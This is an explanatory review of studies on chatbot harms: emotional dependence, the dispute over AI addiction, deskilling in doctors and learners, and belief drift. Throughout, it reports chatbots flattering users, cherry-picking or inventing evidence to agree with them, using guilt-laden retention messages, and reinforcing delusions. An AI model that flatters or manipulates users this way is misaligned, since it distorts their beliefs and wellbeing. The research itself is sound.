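The published odds ratio implies that about 25% of people who had a relationship-seeking version had the dependency profile, compared with about 21% of those who had a relationship-avoiding version. That difference of about 4.3 percentage points amounts to one additional person with the profile for roughly every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking version. The difference was larger between people who had a relationship-seeking version and discussed emotional topics and people who had a relationship-avoiding version and discussed politics. About 27% of the former had the profile, compared with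 18% of the latter, which amounts to one additional person for roughly every 11.

Doctors usually use this measure to count events such as strokes. Here the "harm" is a pattern in questionnaire answers, and nobody knows how many people with this pattern go on to have a problem. The first result is also borderline. If the versions had no effect, chance would produce an increase this large about 2.5% of the time. But the test looked only for an increase, and a test for a difference in either direction would have given about 5%, the conventional limit for significance. The evidence for the combined effect is stronger, at 0.2%.

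### Life outside the conversations

Wanting a chatbot more than one enjoys it matters most if other parts of life suffer. Kirk and colleagues gave participants standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, well-being and social contact before and after the month. The relationship-seeking versions made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or to social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals rule out all but very small average effects of warmth over four weeks. The trial does not show what would have happened without AI, because both groups talked to a chatbot.

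The topic made a small difference. People who discussed their emotions ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics. The emotions group was no worse off than people who had only one session, while the politics group was better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations did no direct damage but took the place of something more beneficial, though this again relies on the non-randomized comparison.

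The relationship-seeking versions raised people's mood after a conversation by 2.5 points compared with the relationship-avoiding versions, but this effect shrank over the month. Someone who asked users about their mood after one session would have found the benefit but no sign that it would fade.

The warmer versions were also more sycophantic. The model's sycophancy score was 37% at the lowest strength tested and 89% at the highest. Some of the effects on participants may therefore come from constant agreement rather than warmth. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, kept its tone the same and varied only how it responded to people's views.

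In one of their studies, 592 people described a personal problem and discussed it once with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. They then imagined talking about the same problem with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18), and felt more strongly that they had already discussed the problem enough (d = 0.26). One session could change what people expected of a conversation, but the study could not show how their actual conversations went.

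The researchers then followed 1,364 US adults for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal problems 12 times with a chatbot that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging, depending on the group. A fourth group had no chatbot. At the end, people in the sycophantic group were almost as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). They spent no less time with other people.

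The difference in satisfaction is small, and both groups were fairly satisfied. It comes from one of many measures, which the researchers planned in advance but classed as exploratory. Because the study compared two kinds of chatbot, the difference is evidence about sycophancy, not about chatbots in general. The gap could also have arisen because the neutral conversations helped people get on better with their friends.

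It is also unclear how much of this harm builds up over time. The shift towards asking the chatbot for advice appeared early in the trial and then persisted, so later sessions may have added little. But participants did feel more understood by the chatbot from session to session, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the gap in satisfaction was statistically linked to how closely the chatbot matched the people in participants' lives at making them feel understood. Participants may have begun to judge their friends against a chatbot that always agreed with them. This explanation is less certain than the gap in satisfaction itself, because the researchers randomised the type of chatbot and not how understood participants felt.

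Sycophancy also attracts users. In another study, 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Chatbots compared with word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) examined whether people would be better off without a companion chatbot. They assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games such as Wordle, for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

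This result supports the sceptics, but a trial with fewer than 80 people in each group can reliably detect only fairly large effects. If Replika had lowered social health by 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the effect on satisfaction in the sycophancy trial, a study this small would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. The result makes a large average effect over three weeks unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

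One measure did change. After one week and after two, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for someone to talk to, for support and for company, but the difference had gone by day 21. A one-week trial would have found an effect of chatbots on people's social needs, so repeated measurement can also show that an early effect does not last. The early effect was also ambiguous, because Replika may have encouraged people to seek company or may have left them feeling that they lacked it.

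Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike said it had affected their relationships more, generally for the better. But their scores on the detailed social health questionnaire showed no such link. They may have noticed an effect the questionnaire missed, or they may have given an app they liked too much credit.

The strongest evidence against dependence came four weeks after the trial, when participants were no longer paid to continue. Among people who answered the follow-up survey, 22% had kept using Replika after the study ended, compared with 62% who had kept playing the games. Only six of the 65 Replika users were still using it at four weeks. The follow-up measured wanting by what people did in their own time, which the trial by Kirk and colleagues could not do. However, these participants were randomly assigned to a companion app, and people who seek one out may respond differently.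 Six continuing users are also too few to show whether any had trouble stopping.

### Loneliness and heavy use

Many people say that chatbots relieve their loneliness. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for four weeks. By the end, they were slightly less lonely but were also socialising slightly less. The trial, run by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

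Participants used GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They were randomly assigned to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. After controlling for time spent, both voice groups ended the month a little less lonely and less emotionally dependent than the text group. This is surprising if one expects a more humanlike chatbot to create more attachment. But the voice groups also spent longer talking to the chatbot, so controlling for time removes part of the voice's effect and weakens the advantage of random assignment.

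In the best-known result, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the month lonelier, saw other people less and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. The associations were small, and participants chose how long to talk rather than being randomly assigned a length of time. Fang and colleagues accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but a job loss or a break-up during the month could still explain both the heavy use and the loneliness. The team also contributed to an analysis of ChatGPT logs by Phang and colleagues, which has the same limitation in its findings on heavy users.

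A longer study can at least examine which change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. The researchers tested whether loneliness predicted later use of AI for companionship and whether that use predicted later loneliness.

The result depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, an increase in social chatbot use predicted an increase in loneliness. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The single question may have picked up short-lived feelings that the broader measure smoothed out, or the first result may have been due to chance.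 The researchers call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is therefore somewhat better than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier. Loneliness and chatbot use could also reinforce each other. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found positive links in both directions. Pooling studies gives a more precise estimate of an association, but if the same outside causes affect most of the studies, they will affect the pooled result too.

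Random assignment deals with this problem, but the four trials of Llama, GPT-4o and Replika lasted only three or four weeks. An earlier trial that Guingrich and Graziano describe lasted five weeks. A harm that takes six months to develop would not show up in any of them. The year-long survey could detect it but could not establish that chatbots caused it.

### How far the results apply to newer models

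Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026, but the models they used, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, date from 2024. Guingrich and Graziano tested the Replika app with all its features. Users of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 may not respond in the same way.

Newer models could be better or worse in this respect. Kirk and colleagues had a language model rate 100 AI models released from 2023 to 2025, and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model corresponded to λ = 0.28, not far below the level at which attachment peaked. If the trend continued, the next models came closer to that peak and may then have passed it. But OpenAI has since added emotional reliance to its release tests, and other developers may also have made their models less relationship-seeking. A dose-response curve of this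 kind could help estimate a new model's effect, if people respond to that model as they did to the steered Llama.

### The dispute over chatbot addiction

"Addiction" is a stronger claim than "dependence". A team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo reviewed the evidence for addiction to AI in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that the 12 studies in the review showed neither true psychological attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction.

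The reviewers set a high standard for both attachment and problematic use. In attachment theory, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, gains the confidence to explore the world from them, and suffers when separated from them. The trial by Kirk and colleagues measured distress at separation and the wish to discuss problems between sessions, but not whether the chatbot gave people the confidence to do other things. For problematic use, the reviewers look for a loss of control, use that crowds out other priorities, or use that continues despite real harm. By these criteria, someone who talks to a chatbot every night for reassurance doesn't necessarily have a disorder.

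Some of the people in the reviewed studies clearly benefited. In a survey of students who used Replika, 90% reported loneliness, and 90% felt that the chatbot gave them moderate to high social support. Some described the kind of relief they might get from therapy. A survey like this shows what users valued, but it would have missed people who had tried the app and given up on it.

The review has its own limits. It covers research from 2010 to 2025 and includes robots and older scripted chatbots alongside modern language models. The original records of the literature search had not survived, so every study had to be checked again, and the review does not claim that the resulting set is complete. Most importantly, the failure of 12 studies to demonstrate addiction does not show that nobody is addicted.

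Karen Shen, Dongwook Yoon and colleagues take the opposite view. In a study presented at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction, they examined 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to AI chatbots or feared they might be. According to *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, a summary from the University of British Columbia, the team compared the posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including relapse and conflict with the rest of life. Some people could not stop thinking about the chatbot or became anxious when they tried to quit. Others described damage to their work, studies or relationships. One poster wrote, "Whenever I delete the app, I just redownload it."

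The posts fell into three main patterns: role play in fantasy worlds, emotional attachment to the chatbot as a friend or partner, and an endless search for information. The third pattern does not involve companionship. It fits a surprising result from the trial by Fang and colleagues, in which impersonal conversations were associated with more emotional dependence than open-ended ones among heavy users.

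Shen and colleagues also blame the design of some products. When users tried to delete their accounts on Character.AI, a companion service, a message warned them that they would lose "the love we shared". *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review from relationship science, notes that bots that appear needy and rewards for frequent use can make people feel obliged to return. It cites a survey of 123 Replika users in which those with a closer relationship to the chatbot reported more signs of dependence, such as withdrawal symptoms. The survey was done at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether closeness led to dependence.

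Yoon complains that some researchers deny that AI addiction is "even a real issue". The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because the review assesses whether studies have established a disorder, while the Reddit study describes what people report when they think they have one. The posts are good evidence that some people experience their chatbot use as compulsive and harmful. They cannot show how common this is, because the researchers selected posts in which people already described themselves that way. They also cannot show whether those people would have been absorbed in something else, such as video games, if chatbots didn't exist.

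The trials also do not show whether a small share of users develop serious compulsions. Suppose that one user in a thousand did so within a month. The trial by Kirk and colleagues would have included about two such people, far too few to noticeably change an average. Among a billion users, the same rate would mean a million people. If researchers tell participants when to talk to an AI and pay them for it, they also cannot easily find out who would be unable to stop.

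Progress is slow partly because researchers don't agree on what they are measuring. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, describes one study that defines addiction as excessive attachment and difficulty stopping, and another that emphasises a feeling of "incompleteness" when the AI is unavailable. Many questionnaires are adapted from scales for social media, smartphones or the internet. The scoping review on mental health harms warns that some of the newer ones may confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence, in which people rely on a chatbot to get things done. An accountant who struggles to finish monthly reports without AI could score highly on such a scale without feeling attached to the chatbot.

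## Loss of skill

An accountant who prepares monthly reports with AI may be losing a skill, but the loss doesn't show in the reports because, as long as the AI is working, it can make up for whatever the accountant has forgotten.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor spots 80% of the growths in patients' bowels, software spots 90%, and their misses are independent. Together they miss 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, and find 98%. If the doctor's own rate falls to 60%, the pair still finds 96%, so a 20-point drop in the doctor's rate lowers the hospital's rate by only two points. If the supplier then improves the software to 95%, the pair finds 98% again, and the hospital's figures no longer show the loss. The loss becomes visible only when the doctor has to work without the software, or when the software fails.

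To detect a loss of skill, researchers have to test people without the tool and compare the results with an earlier test of the same people or with a group that never used it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) mentions a study by Wiles and colleagues of consultants who could do technical work with AI but not afterwards without it. The consultants had gained no lasting skill, but that isn't evidence that they had lost any.

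People may lose a skill, never acquire it, or become unable to check the tool's work. Checking work takes a somewhat different ability from doing it, as when an editor can spot a bad paragraph without being able to write a good one. Most of the evidence on these harms comes from medicine and education. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) found no papers on deskilling at the leading AI conferences.

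### Experienced doctors

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software at the end of 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Because the centres were in a trial, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could see how doctors who now used AI regularly performed without it.

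The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The difference is 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The detection rate was 25.3% on days when the software was on, no better than before the doctors had it. A hospital that compared days with and without the software would still have concluded that it raised detection by about three percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials of AI in colonoscopy may have overstated its benefit in the same way, because the doctors in the unassisted group had already grown used to AI.

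The study had no comparison centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. One large change was Poland's suspension of its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity to examine patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference to the result, but the reason for the examination was missing from the records of over a third of patients. The researchers also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

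Even if AI caused the decline, three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study with Budzyń, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance. Doctors who expect software to catch what they miss may look less carefully, even when it is off. In that case they would still have the skill, and their performance might recover within days.

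Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested whether the effect lasts. They followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before, during and after their use of detection software. Six were experienced, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp (a growth of any type) of at least 5 mm, so the rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

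| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after giving up the software than before they had it. Among the experienced doctors, three found polyps less often and three more often. The confidence interval for this group extends to a fall of about five points, so a loss almost as large as the Polish one remains possible.

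Both results could also be right. When the researchers measured their unassisted work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear once doctors stop using the software. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on it, since it didn't improve their results.

The less experienced doctors' results are harder to interpret because these doctors were still learning. Their last phase came on average 17 months after their first, and they might have improved more without AI. Three of the seven did fewer than 30 examinations in their last phase.

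A cumulative loss should get worse with use. Neither study tested whether the doctors who had used AI most had lost the most skill, so the Polish result is consistent with either a slow decline or a change of habit in the first few weeks. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline and doctors who were already good at it improved faster. But ordinary learning over those three years could have hidden a loss.

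In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) calls the Polish result a "signal", his term for findings from a single study or from designs open to other explanations. That seems right, since the result is a good reason to run a larger trial with a control group but not enough to establish that AI reduces medical skill.

The year-long study by Ehsan and colleagues describes a gradual change more directly. It covered 42 people in cancer care, including 15 radiation oncologists, 12 physicists and seven dosimetrists, who draw up the treatment plans. The researchers held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which clinicians thought aloud as they worked. One participant said, "I've no idea why the AI suggested it, but I accept it anyway." According to Ehsan and colleagues, the early changes later became lasting harm, including weaker manual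 skills and clinicians' doubts about the purpose of their profession.

This is evidence about whether skill loss builds up over time, but it comes only from the clinicians' own accounts, and people who practise less may assume they have got worse. The researchers also changed the software during the year, at the clinicians' request, to show which colleagues had contributed to a plan and why. The later months therefore don't show what happens if an employer keeps such a system running unchanged.

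### Learners

The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is stronger, because it comes from randomised experiments. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes one at a large Turkish high school. According to PsyPost, nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that had safeguards to protect learning, and some without AI. They then took an exam without help.

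Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought the chatbot was a great success. The students who used AI, including high achievers, also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

The safeguarded version raised practice scores by 127% and almost eliminated the harm in the exam. But its users did no better in the exam than students who had practised without AI.

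This was a one-off failure to learn. The students didn't lose any mathematics they already knew, and we can't tell from the 17% figure whether the gap widened from session to session. Someone who studied this way for years might accumulate gaps, especially in a subject where each topic builds on the last. They might also catch up before an important exam or find a better way to use the chatbot. A trial would have to follow students for several terms to test this. FutureEd discusses a newer working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (June 2026), but it had not been peer reviewed and does not settle how much AI harms learning.

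Shen and Tamkin, working at Anthropic, ran a similar experiment with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin describe this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The effect was fairly large (d = 0.74), but with so few participants the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant.

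The groups differed most on questions about debugging (finding and fixing errors in code). Programmers without AI encountered a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, so they had more practice. This comparison was exploratory, but it fits the idea that people learn to spot mistakes by making them.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter too. Four participants who had it write all the code averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and because participants chose their own approach, those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers to begin with.

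The study took about an hour, so it too measured a failure to learn rather than a cumulative loss. Shen and Tamkin point out that skills normally form over months or years. They also told participants to work as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee, which gave them little reason to learn the library. A programmer who needed the library for a job might have taken more care. But Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, which do more of the work.

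In their pilot studies, 35% of the people recruited through one platform and assigned to work without AI used it anyway. After the researchers gave stricter warnings, about 25% still did. If a study doesn't catch this, its "unaided" scores partly reflect the AI's help, and the difference between the groups shrinks.

Training with AI doesn't always seem to harm skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who had learned colonoscopy with detection software and doctors who had learned without it. The doctors who trained with AI later did better. The study had only six doctors, so the difference could easily reflect who they were or who taught them. But detection software points to something the trainee then has to examine, which may teach more than a chatbot that supplies the answer.

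### The calculator argument

People have given up some skills, such as long division, without regret. The printing press put scribes out of work, as *The AI Deskilling Paradox* in Communications of the ACM notes, and few people want their job back. If a tool is always available and does the work at least as well as a person, losing the unaided skill does no harm, and people can do something more useful with the time they would have used to practise. On this view, the exam in the Turkish experiment tested students under conditions they will rarely meet again.

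The argument clearly holds for some skills, but it depends on the tool being available when people need it, and on its answers being right or somebody noticing when they aren't.

The cost of a missing tool depends on how often it is missing. Let g be the improvement when people have the tool, l the loss when they have to work without it, and q the share of cases in which they don't have it. Both g and l are relative to people who never used the tool. It does more good than harm if

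(1 − q) × g > q × l

Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors gain that much when the software is available and lose the 6.0 points found in the Polish study when it is missing, the software raises detection overall unless it is missing in more than 57% of examinations. So hospitals could be right to use AI even if the Polish result is correct and the software sometimes breaks down.

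The answer changes if the unassisted doctors in those trials had already lost six points. The true gain would then be only 2.1 points, and the software would do net harm if it were unavailable for more than 26% of examinations. At the Polish centres, the detection rate with AI was no higher than before AI, so there was no gain to offset the loss. To settle this, researchers would need to compare doctors who use AI with doctors who have never used it.

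The formula also gives every case equal weight. That may be reasonable for routine examinations, but a pilot may need to take over in an emergency when automation fails. According to Fortune, there is already evidence that people in aviation rely on automation at the expense of safety.

Calculators rarely make mistakes, so people don't need to check their arithmetic. AI systems do make mistakes, and a person who reviews their work can correct some of them but may also change answers that were right. Suppose a system is right in a share a of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and spoils a share w of its right answers. The review changes accuracy by

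(1 − a) × c − a × w

Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer changes 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. If the reviewer also corrects 60% of the system's errors, review raises accuracy to 91.5%. If the reviewer's skill declines and they correct only 40%, accuracy is 89.5%, which is worse than with no review.

Some evidence suggests that the ability to check AI output is vulnerable. Shen and Tamkin's experiment found a gap in debugging, the skill a programmer needs to supervise AI-written code. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled doctors despite their training in how AI works, but that trial measured misplaced trust rather than the loss of an ability the doctors once had.

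The same formula supports the calculator argument. If the system is right 99% of the time, even the better reviewer lowers accuracy by more than four points. Sánchez describes another trial, based on written cases, in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% for diagnostic reasoning. Doctors who could consult it scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%. In such a case, improving the system may make more sense than preserving the reviewer's skill. But somebody still has to establish that the system is right 99% of the time, and notice if it gets worse or is given a kind of case it handles badly. That may take only a few experts, but they still need a way to learn the skill.

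The argument is weakest for people who never had the skill. Adults who mistype a number into a calculator often notice because they learned enough arithmetic to expect a very different answer. A beginner who has always used AI may have no such expectation, and no earlier ability to compare with their present one. The clinicians in the cancer study suspected that they were getting rusty, but the Turkish students thought they were learning.

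In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers with more than seven years' experience also scored lower on average if they had used AI, because the library was new to them. Still, they could read code and draw on what they had learned from mistakes over their careers. Matt Beane, who studies technology and work, argues in Communications of the ACM that AI makes senior engineers more productive but can hold back younger ones, who used to learn by working alongside them.

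Kevin Crowston, an information scientist, proposes in the same article that society should treat some skills as non-negotiable, such as being able to verify a calculation, write clearly and analyse information. People may not have to give up AI while they learn these skills. The safeguarded chatbot in the Turkish experiment largely avoided the harm to learning, though nobody has shown that this would hold after several years of use.

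## Belief drift

People who can't check a chatbot's answers have to trust them. If the chatbot tends to agree with them, they may become more confident in an idea without learning anything new about it. Over many conversations, their beliefs could drift far from the evidence.

### How small affirmations add up

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest to state in odds. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and

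new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the idea were true than if it were false.

Suppose someone thinks their new theory of physics has a 1% chance of being right (the numbers here are invented). They describe it to a chatbot, which calls it promising. They treat this as weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, which would be correct for an adviser who praises 88% of true theories and 80% of false ones. The odds rise from 1/99 to 1.1/99, and the probability from 1% to about 1.1%.

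If the user has the same conversation again and again, and counts each one as independent evidence, the odds after n sessions are 1.1ⁿ/99. Taking logarithms turns the repeated multiplication into addition:

log-odds after n sessions = ln(1/99) + n × ln(1.1) ≈ −4.60 + 0.095n

A probability of 50% corresponds to log-odds of zero, which the user passes in the 49th session.

| Sessions | Belief that the theory is right |
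|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.6% |
| 20 | 6.4% |
| 30 | 15.0% |
| 40 | 31.4% |
| 49 | 51.9% |
| 97 | 99.1% |

Every session adds 0.095 to the log-odds, but in percentage points the first session adds only 0.1 and the 49th adds 2.4. Someone who measured the effect of the first conversation would therefore find almost nothing. The drift is cumulative, because removing any one of the 49 sessions would still leave the user at 49.5%.

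The result depends on the user counting each agreement as new evidence. It usually isn't new, because the same chatbot is judging the same idea, perhaps with a record of what it said last time. If the chatbot would have praised the theory whether or not it was true, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the user's confidence in it should stay at 1% after any number of sessions. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) explains that chatbots may praise too readily because developers train them towards the replies that raters prefer in a single session, and raters often prefer agreement.

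Even a partial discount can stop the drift. If the user gives each new agreement 90% of the weight of the one before, in log-odds, the belief levels off at about 2.6%. A friend who voices doubts after every fifth session also cancels the drift if the user gives those doubts a likelihood ratio of 0.62. Dependence could therefore make belief drift worse if it leads the user to stop seeing friends.

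### A model of delusional spirals

The physics enthusiast miscounts the evidence. But in the model Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues built for *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), even a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly can become almost certain of something false.

The user and a chatbot discuss a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The user starts at 50%, and each round has four steps:

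1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the user's opinion, even if it has to make something up. Otherwise, it picks one at random and reports it truthfully.
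4. The user updates their belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, so a user becomes over 99% sure of the false answer once the reports for it outnumber those for the true one by 12. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral. For each level of sycophancy, they simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds.

Spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. They were significantly more common even when the chatbot was sycophantic in only 10% of rounds, and half of the users spiralled when it was always sycophantic. A chatbot that made up random claims at the same rate caused fewer spirals, because its errors didn't follow the user's opinion. With a sycophantic chatbot, a user's early lean towards one answer produces more support for that answer, which strengthens the lean.

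The researchers then tried two remedies. First, they forbade the chatbot from saying anything false. This led to fewer spirals but did not end them, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to report. For example, it could mention a child's severe reaction to a flu shot and leave out a study that found no link between vaccines and autism.

The second remedy was to warn users that the chatbot may be sycophantic. A warned user tries to work out how often it is, while also trying to answer the original question. Warnings also reduced spirals, but spirals remained more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the flattery became easy to recognise. With both remedies combined, a sycophantic chatbot limited to true statements misled warned users more often than one that invented evidence, probably because selective use of true statements is harder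 to detect.

The model shows that sycophancy could make users certain of something false even if they reason without error, but it can't show how often this happens. Users in the model get information about the question only from the chatbot and never leave the conversation early. Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people can resist, but a less logical person could do better by asking a doctor or by not caring what a chatbot says. Users who start out more confident of the truth also spiral less often. The model doesn't specify how long a round takes, so the 100 rounds could take place in one afternoon or over 100 days.

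Experiments with people provide some evidence that warnings help. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), researchers showed a general warning to randomly selected participants before they talked to a model that was trying to change their minds. The warning offered some protection, but the study tested a single conversation with a persuasive model, and the effect may be different when people talk for months to a model that flatters them. Chandra and colleagues note that two men whose delusions the press had reported came to suspect their chatbots of flattery and carried on anyway.

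### Conversations that reinforce delusions

A delusion is a false belief that a person holds despite clear evidence against it. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them through a support group. The histories contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was about 82, so a few must have been extremely long.

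The researchers had a language model label the messages for 28 features and checked a sample by hand. The model marked 15.5% of the users' messages as delusional. The chatbot attributed great significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of its messages. In one, it told a user that their insight was the kind of thing that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average for more than twice as long as it otherwise would have.

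These figures come only from chat histories with signs of delusion. The study had no comparison group, so the chatbots may have flattered other users just as much without harming them. The labels were also imperfect, agreeing with the human majority in about 78% of the checked cases. Most of the messages that the researchers could trace to a specific model came from GPT-4o.

The users may have led the chatbots into the delusions, or the chatbots may have led the users. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tried to separate the two with chat histories from 19 people who had experienced delusions, about 390,000 messages in all. Their model predicts whether a message will endorse a delusion from the delusional messages before it:

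log-odds = baseline + influence of the other side's messages + influence of one's own messages

The influence of each delusional message adds to that of earlier ones, then fades. The users' influence on the chatbot was strong but brief, fading by half in less than half a turn. The chatbot's influence on the users was weaker at first but lasted nearly twice as long. On average, the chatbot's earlier delusional messages made the odds of a delusional next message from the user about 1.5 times as high.

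The chatbot's own earlier statements had the largest influence, raising the odds by a factor of about three. A chatbot that has endorsed a delusion tends to stay consistent with what it said, even without further encouragement from the user. If so, a chatbot would need to be able to take back its own mistakes as well as avoid echoing its user.

A version of the model in which chatbots had no influence on users fitted the data much worse. This is evidence against the view that chatbots only echo delusions that would have developed anyway, but Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove causation. For example, a user who hasn't slept for three days might write increasingly strange messages whatever the chatbot says. An experiment could settle the question, but trying to induce delusions in people would be unethical. The influences also faded within a few turns, so the model describes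 how delusions persist within conversations but is less informative about how beliefs change over months.

### The effect of a long history on the chatbot

Researchers can experiment on the chatbot's side of a conversation without putting anyone at risk. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) used a 116-turn conversation in which a researcher had played "Lee", a depressed and isolated man who comes to believe that he lives in a computer simulation. Five models answered 12 worrying messages, for example about stopping psychiatric medication, after seeing none of the conversation, its first 50 turns or all 116. Raters who did not know which model had written a reply scored it for risk from 0 to 3.

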